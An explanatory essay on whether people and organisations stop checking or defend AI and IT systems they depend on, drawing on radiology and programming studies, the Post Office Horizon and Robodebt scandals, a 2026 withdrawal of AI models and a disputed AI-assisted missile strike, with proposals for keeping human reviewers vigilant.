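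Beginners might even learn from detection software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software did better colonoscopies later, but it studied only six doctors. In education, however, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students who used generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained less of what they studied, and that the effect depended on supervision. Software that marks a suspicious spot leaves the doctor to examine it, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem for the student.

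If radiologists do lose skill, checking becomes less worthwhile. Take the system in the table that misses one tumour in 2,000 scans. If a radiologist's skill declined until re-reading caught only 20 percent of the system's misses instead of 80 percent, each check would save $10 on average instead of $40, which is no more than the check costs. She would then have no reason to check, and would get even less practice.

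Lost skill also makes the AI system harder to leave, because the hospital would have to retrain its staff first. According to system justification theory, people are most likely to defend a system when it is hard to leave. Inattention could therefore make staff more likely to defend the system later.

### Is any of this defence?

An operator who has stopped checking an AI system out of inattention would probably start again if a colleague showed her a mistake or if she were rewarded for finding mistakes. An operator who is defending her belief in the system would be more likely to dispute the mistake or avoid looking for others.

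So far, most people shown their results have reacted as if they had merely stopped checking. Halfway through the programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed. Participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden defects before seeing this and 51 percent afterwards. A rough calculation that treats the two halves as separate groups puts the improvement between 1 and 46 percentage points. Some of the improvement may also come from practice, because every participant saw the results and there was no comparison group.

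In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent among the others, but still followed most of them. Rewards and feedback made people think harder in general, and this group solved 64 percent of the puzzles without the chatbot, compared with 42 percent among the others. When the chatbot was available and wrong, they solved only 46 percent and the others 31 percent, so accuracy dropped more in the group with rewards and feedback.

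There is a simpler explanation for that persistence than loyalty. The chatbot gave a plausible answer with a short rationale, and people who learned that its last answer was wrong still couldn't tell whether the next one was. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) similarly found that advice from AI made people less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy.

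Seeing an AI system make mistakes can also severely damage people's trust in it. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* describes work by Dietvorst and colleagues on "algorithm aversion", in which people who saw an algorithm and a human make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human. This is nearly the opposite of defending the algorithm. But these people could use a human forecaster instead, an option not open to a department that can't read its scans without AI.

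Lower trust doesn't always lead to more checking. A radiologist who distrusts an AI system but is resigned to using it may have no time to re-read the scans. A programmer may be annoyed by an agent's mistake and still accept its next piece of work an hour later without checking it.

Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that vigilance is short-lived. When a task with a hidden defect came right after one where the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When they had done one task with correct code in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = .046), but the second figure comes from only six people. It is also far below the 39 percent of hidden defects that participants fixed when the defect came before the visible failure. If their vigilance had only faded, the fix rate should have returned to about 39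 percent. Perhaps the correct code reassured them, or perhaps the figure is so low by chance.

After seeing their results, participants were still about as sure as before that their programs with hidden defects met the requirements (4.09 out of 5, compared with 4.17). This is the main sign that could suggest they were defending the agent, but ordinary overconfidence explains it well enough, because they were rating their own finished work as much as the agent's.

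None of these experiments is a fair test of system justification theory, because the participants could mostly do the tasks without AI, had used the system for an hour or two, and would never have to use it again. In the 2012 experiments by Shepherd and Kay, people who felt dependent became less interested in bad news, but nobody had to check anything. People could also be inattentive and want to defend the system at the same time. Someone who mildly prefers not to find faults might still look for them if paid enough.

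Researchers could test this better by taking radiologists who had used a diagnostic system for years and showing a randomly chosen half of them a report of tumours it had missed. They could then add scans with known tumours to everyone's work and count how many each radiologist caught over the next month. If the radiologists were only inattentive, those who read the report should catch more, whether or not their department could manage without AI. If those in departments that couldn't manage without it dismissed the report and checked no more than before, that would be much better evidence than any so far that people defend AI systems they depend on.

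### What gets people checking again

Payment and feedback have the clearest effects. Together they roughly doubled how often Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers, though the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Hospitals rarely tie pay to errors, but holding radiologists accountable for misses should work similarly, because it shifts some of the patient's loss onto the person who decides whether to check. It may also backfire, since radiologists who expect blame for a miss have a reason not to report it. Feedback is hard to provide because a missed tumour may take years to become apparent.

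Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. Shaw recommends that people form their own answer before using AI to challenge it, at least when they want to keep a skill. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait before they could see the AI's explanation. These made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept correct advice. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that lets its customers choose will probably end up selling less effective designs.

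Explanations help only if they make checking easier. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explaining the AI system's answers made people less likely to accept wrong ones in harder mazes. It made no difference in easy mazes, because solving the maze took no more effort than reading the explanation. Simpler explanations also helped more than complicated ones. For a radiologist, a box around the suspicious area might be useful, but three paragraphs on why a scan is clear would probably take longer to read than checking the scan again.

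An explanation can also persuade people of something wrong. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people moral dilemmas, and most of them first heard answers that went against what people normally choose. Some heard bare answers from what they believed was an AI system, and others heard similar answers with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. Those who heard the justifications conformed considerably more (*d* = 0.80), almost as much as people who heard the answers from a unanimous group of humans. Moral dilemmas have no answer to look up, so the participants couldn't use the reasons to catch a mistake. An operator who can't verify a medical explanation may be in a similar position.

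Regular practice without AI should preserve skill, but the evidence is thin. The Norwegian doctors performed about as well as before after they stopped using the software, which suggests that a period of AI use needn't do lasting harm. But the trial didn't compare doctors who regularly practised without AI with doctors who didn't. A hospital could try this cheaply by having each radiologist read one morning's scans a week before seeing the system's results. This would keep radiologists in practice, and their disagreements with the system would help the hospital find mistakes by either.

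Hospitals could also let radiologists encounter errors more often by adding scans with known tumours to the queue and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. A single reminder probably wouldn't be enough if vigilance fades as quickly as it seemed to among the programmers. Asking for fewer checks might also help. Anthropic's testers faced repeated approval requests, nearly all for harmless commands. A radiologist who must confirm 200 clean scans a day has a similar job, and would probably do better with 20 scans and enough time to read them.

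## Do organisations and governments defend systems they cannot easily leave?

Organisations sometimes defend a failing system for years, often mainly for reasons other than dependence. The British Post Office maintained for almost two decades that its accounting software, Horizon, was reliable, and prosecuted people who ran its branches over losses that never happened. Fear of legal consequences could explain its denials at least as well as system justification could.

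Neither Horizon nor Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme with a similar history, was modern AI. Both are well documented because they failed badly enough to cause public inquiries. They can show how an organisation comes to deny a fault, but not how often this happens, because faults that are fixed quickly do not lead to public inquiries.

### Horizon and the postmasters

The Post Office began installing its Horizon IT system in September 1999 and finished about two years later. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that every branch has since used some version of it as an "integral part" of its business. Horizon was never going to be easy to leave. In closing statements to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the government's lawyer cited the former minister Lord Mandelson, who said that the alternative to going ahead with Horizon had been very unclear, both technically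 and financially.

Horizon had bugs that could make a branch's accounts show a loss when no money was missing. Some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew this before the rollout began. Postmasters, who ran the branches, started complaining almost at once. The Post Office replied that the data was reliable, made postmasters pay for the apparent losses, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands responsible for losses.

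By 2010 some MPs had taken up the complaints and Channel 4 was proposing a news report. Ismay (2010), the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, wrote what he called an objective review for the managing director. He concluded that Horizon was "robust" and that the missing money was "due to theft in the branch". He described the system's passwords, backups and tamper-proof logs at length, but did not have it audited. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* reports that he relied on the Post Office's own IT staff and a senior Fujitsu engineer. He told the inquiry that, short of an audit, he didn't know what else he could have done.

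About two months later, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that had affected around 40 branches, none of which had yet been told. The bug made a discrepancy disappear from the branch's screen but left it in the central accounts, so the postmaster would think the books balanced. According to the notes of the meeting, published as the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Receipts/Payments Mismatch issue notes* (2023), branches might lose confidence in Horizon if the bug became widely known. That might also give them "ammunition" to blame Horizon for future discrepancies, and it might affect current legal cases.

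The staff considered changing the branches' figures remotely, writing off about £20,000, or recovering and refunding the money through the usual process. The third option required giving the branches an explanation. The staff recommended it, but noted that it risked revealing that Horizon could lose data.

The government owned the Post Office and employed officials to scrutinise it. According to the government's own closing statement, those officials often did little more than repeat to ministers what the Post Office had told them. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, one of the few ministers who had doubts at the time, said the officials had lost their objectivity. Their dependence on the Post Office for information was enough to make their oversight weak, even though they didn't use Horizon themselves.

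A lawsuit finally forced the Post Office to face scrutiny. Postmasters had formed a campaign group in 2009, and by 2016 it had about 555 claimants, enough to sue together. In 2019, two judgments by a High Court judge accepted their main arguments. The judges and juries who had convicted postmasters didn't depend on Horizon any more than this judge did, but they had often not seen the evidence of bugs because the Post Office repeatedly failed to disclose evidence it should have disclosed.

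### Who believed it?

The best evidence of sincere belief comes from the lawyers of Paula Vennells, who was chief executive when the Post Office separated from Royal Mail in 2012. They told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that her staff had kept assuring her that Horizon worked, and that nobody told her about the 2010 bug until May 2013. An internal report from 2009 said that legal advice gave "no reason to doubt the system's integrity". In 2013 a briefing described two known bugs as a red herring. That July, Second Sight, a firm of outside investigators, reported no evidence of system-wide problems, although it raised other serious concerns. The lawyers were arguing for their client, but they relied on documents from the time, which are better evidence than witnesses' memories years later.

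Ismay's review could also be sincere, since the managing director would have gained nothing from a false one. But Ismay could have believed that the system worked and still seen good reasons not to investigate it. Post Office Scandal's *The Ismay Report*, by a journalist who has followed the case for years, quotes his warning that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court. If it appeared to doubt its own system, he wrote, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed", and the courts might also have to reconsider the cases of people already in prison.

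Other documents are clearer evidence of concealment. The notes on the 2010 bug show that staff knew Horizon could lose data and worried that postmasters would find out. Ismay had written in his report that Horizon had no "backdoors" through which anyone could change a branch's accounts. By early 2011, according to Vennells's lawyers, he and another senior manager knew that Fujitsu could do this without the postmaster's knowledge, but he did not correct the report.

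Fujitsu named at least 70 people at the Post Office and Royal Mail who it said knew about bugs in the software. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone could know about the bugs without knowing that a particular postmaster was innocent. Fujitsu also had an interest in spreading the blame.

These documents are consistent with each other because different people knew different things. If a technician knows about a bug but is afraid to report it, and the chief executive hears only that the system works, the organisation will deny the fault without anyone deceiving themselves. System justification theory describes how individuals think, so an organisation's denials are poor evidence for it unless we know what the people involved believed.

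The inquiry may settle some of this. It found in its 2025 volume that some employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could produce false losses. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes, which will examine the evidence in detail, would not be ready for some months.

### Other reasons to deny a fault

Legal liability explains the Post Office's behaviour better than dependence does. In 2010 the Post Office replaced the original Horizon with a new version. If dependence had been its only reason to defend the old software, managers should then have found it easier to admit the old faults. Instead, Ismay stressed that the replacement had nothing to do with doubts about the original. Data from the old version had helped to convict people, so the Post Office still had a reason to defend it. The comparison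 is imperfect, though, because the new version came from the same supplier and also had bugs.

The period after the 2019 judgments is a better test. The Post Office still can't do without Horizon. It had planned to replace the system by 2025, but Fujitsu told the inquiry in December 2024 that the Post Office was no closer to doing so than when the inquiry opened. Yet the Post Office said that it now tells postmasters about known defects within 48 hours, and has to prove that a loss is real before holding anyone responsible. If dependence had been the main cause of the denials, they should have continued even after the judgments made denial expensive.

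The change may be less complete than the Post Office suggests. One closing submission to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry criticised an internal report from June 2024 for still relying on the court's description of the current version of Horizon as "relatively robust". Williams has also warned that this description may no longer be fully justified.

Many faults probably didn't reach senior managers because employees risked their careers by reporting them. The Post Office admitted that junior employees didn't feel able to pass problems upwards. Fujitsu also had reasons to stay quiet, since its contract obliged it to support prosecutions. It depended on the Post Office, at least commercially, and conceded that it had been "inappropriately deferential" to its client.

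The Post Office and Fujitsu disagree about whether the Post Office depended on Fujitsu for its knowledge of the system. The Post Office said it was operationally and technically dependent. Fujitsu called the evidence for this "conspicuously thin", pointing out that the Post Office had its own IT specialists and, at times, its own testing teams. Each company would look better if its account were accepted, so a claim of dependence made after a scandal deserves some suspicion. Dependence can help cause a scandal, but organisations can also claim it as an excuse.

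The effect of sunk cost is harder to test. Sunk cost is money already spent, which a manager should ignore when deciding whether to continue, while exit cost is what leaving would cost. Both were large by the time Horizon reached every branch, so either could explain why the Post Office kept using it. Neither explains very well why the Post Office accused postmasters of theft, since it could have kept the software and admitted the bugs.

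An older distrust of postmasters may explain why managers disbelieved them, even without any loyalty to the software. Fujitsu said that investigations and prosecutions had already risen significantly between 1992 and 1998, after the Post Office introduced an accounting program that preceded Horizon. The government's lawyer spoke of a corporate attitude of contempt for postmasters.

Robodebt shows that a government can also defend a system it could easily stop using. From 2015 to 2019, Australia used it to reclaim welfare payments from people who seemed to have under-reported their income. The scheme often spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while unemployed and entitled to benefits.

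The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned before the launch that this kind of averaging was unlawful. It also found that officials had misled the ombudsman who investigated complaints. As with Horizon, people accused of owing money had to disprove the debt, and a court challenge forced those responsible to act.

But the Australian government was not technically trapped, because its staff had previously checked incomes by asking employers for records. It depended in a sense on the money rather than the software, because it had budgeted for the savings and, by the end, faced repaying a great deal. The same could happen to a hospital that can manage without its AI system but has already promised its board the savings.

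### Two AI models withdrawn in June 2026

The US government has shown that it will cut off access to leading AI models, at least new ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public. Both returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

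The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the administration revoked public access over security fears. Both could be right if Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

Policy analysts mostly criticised how the government had acted. The Brennan Center called the ban chaotic, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a technology adviser to the Biden administration, thought the government had overreacted after failing to hire the experts it needed. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such restrictions will slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. These critics objected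 to arbitrary decisions and their consequences, which they could do without believing that the models were safe.

There is much less public evidence of how Anthropic's customers and the government agencies that used its models reacted. Within two weeks, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted, so it doesn't seem to have been deterred.

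Even so, this was an easy test of whether dependence restrains a government. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so the public had used it for only three days. No hospital had cut its staff or rebuilt its schedule around it, and customers could still use older models or other companies' models. A government would face a harder choice over a model that had handled benefit claims for two years in offices that no longer had enough clerks to process them. The models' return after 19 days is also weak evidence, because either customer pressure or a solution to the security problem might have brought them back.

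The next such decision may be harder to judge from outside. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that in August the administration finalised its "voluntary" framework for advanced models but declined to publish it. As long as the rules are secret, outsiders will struggle to find out if the government ever spares a faulty model because its agencies can't work without it.

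### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The strike raised the question of how much the US military had relied on Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir.

The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Some coverage went further. The French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* attributes the strike to Palantir's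 AI in its headline, but its summary mentions excessive use of Maven as one factor among several.

People can rely too much on a system even when it isn't faulty. If Maven correctly displayed an old record that listed the building as a military site, the software did what it should and people failed to check the record. Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether that happened. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Each target may have had much longer because many people were working at once, but the pace must have left less time for checking, and the Pentagon had also cut staff.

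The Pentagon has not been open about the case. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members, but it delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress were calling for the investigation's findings. Newsweek reports that the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

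Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part Claude had played, if any. If the supplier doesn't know how the military used its model, it can't investigate the model's role, so an investigation depends on the Pentagon being willing to carry one out.

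The Pentagon's silence might be meant to protect a system it needs, but a government at war has other reasons to keep such findings secret, including legal claims and embarrassment. According to Erfan's summary, President Trump publicly blamed Iran before the investigation was close to finished, and that statement would be awkward to correct even if no AI had been involved. The Pentagon's use of Maven after the investigation would be better evidence than its silence. If investigators did find over-reliance and commanders kept the same pace without restoring the staff who check targets, that would suggest they could no longer give Maven up, though not that they thought well of it.

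### Making a system easier to leave

If people defend systems because they feel trapped, they should be more willing to admit faults when the systems are easier to leave. The small experiments on inescapability support this only weakly. But making systems easier to leave would also help where managers see a fault clearly and keep quiet because they can't afford to act on it. It would do little about legal liability, since a company that replaces its software can still be sued over what the old version did.

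A tested fallback is the most direct remedy, and Horizon's early history offers some evidence for it. In late 1999 a minister, Alan Johnson, learned of problems with the system's accounting and had the rollout paused for an extended period. A pause was practical because many branches could still keep their accounts on paper. Once every branch used Horizon, the Post Office no longer had that option, and it defended the system for years. This evidence is only suggestive, because other things changed as well and the rollout resumed on assurances that proved unreliable.

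The fallback has to work in practice. A hospital could read one day's scans each month without AI and record how many it completes and how long patients wait. If it completes only a third of its usual number, managers will know how dependent the hospital is on AI before a fault occurs.

Having a second AI supplier ready to take over also makes it easier to drop the first, though not to stop using AI altogether. During the June withdrawal, a business with a working connection to another company's model could have switched quickly. But the government restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI that month, so two suppliers can be vulnerable to the same decision. A hospital would do better to routinely send some scans to a second system, because disagreements between the two would also reveal errors.

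Portability rules, which let customers take their data or settings to another supplier, have better evidence behind them, though it comes from the telephone industry. In 2007 the economist Brian Viard published a study of a change that let American businesses keep their toll-free numbers when they switched carrier. AT&T and MCI cut their prices in response, which suggests that customers who can leave get better treatment. Viard did not study whether those customers also became more critical of their carriers. For AI, the rules would need to cover records of what a system advised and what staff did in response. An inspector could use the same records to look for mistakes.

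The strongest evidence supports using reviewers who don't depend on those they review. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and the auditors had depended on the factories for money, not on a system for their daily work. But it shows that dependence can corrupt inspections, and that changing how inspectors are chosen, paid and checked can largely correct this.

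An independent reviewer also needs access to more than what the organisation chooses to hand over. Second Sight came from outside the Post Office but relied on it for much of its information, and in 2013 it reported no system-wide problems. The High Court, which could order disclosure, later found such problems. For a hospital, a suitable reviewer might be a radiologist from another hospital that doesn't use the same system, with the right to retrieve any scan from the archive and read it herself.
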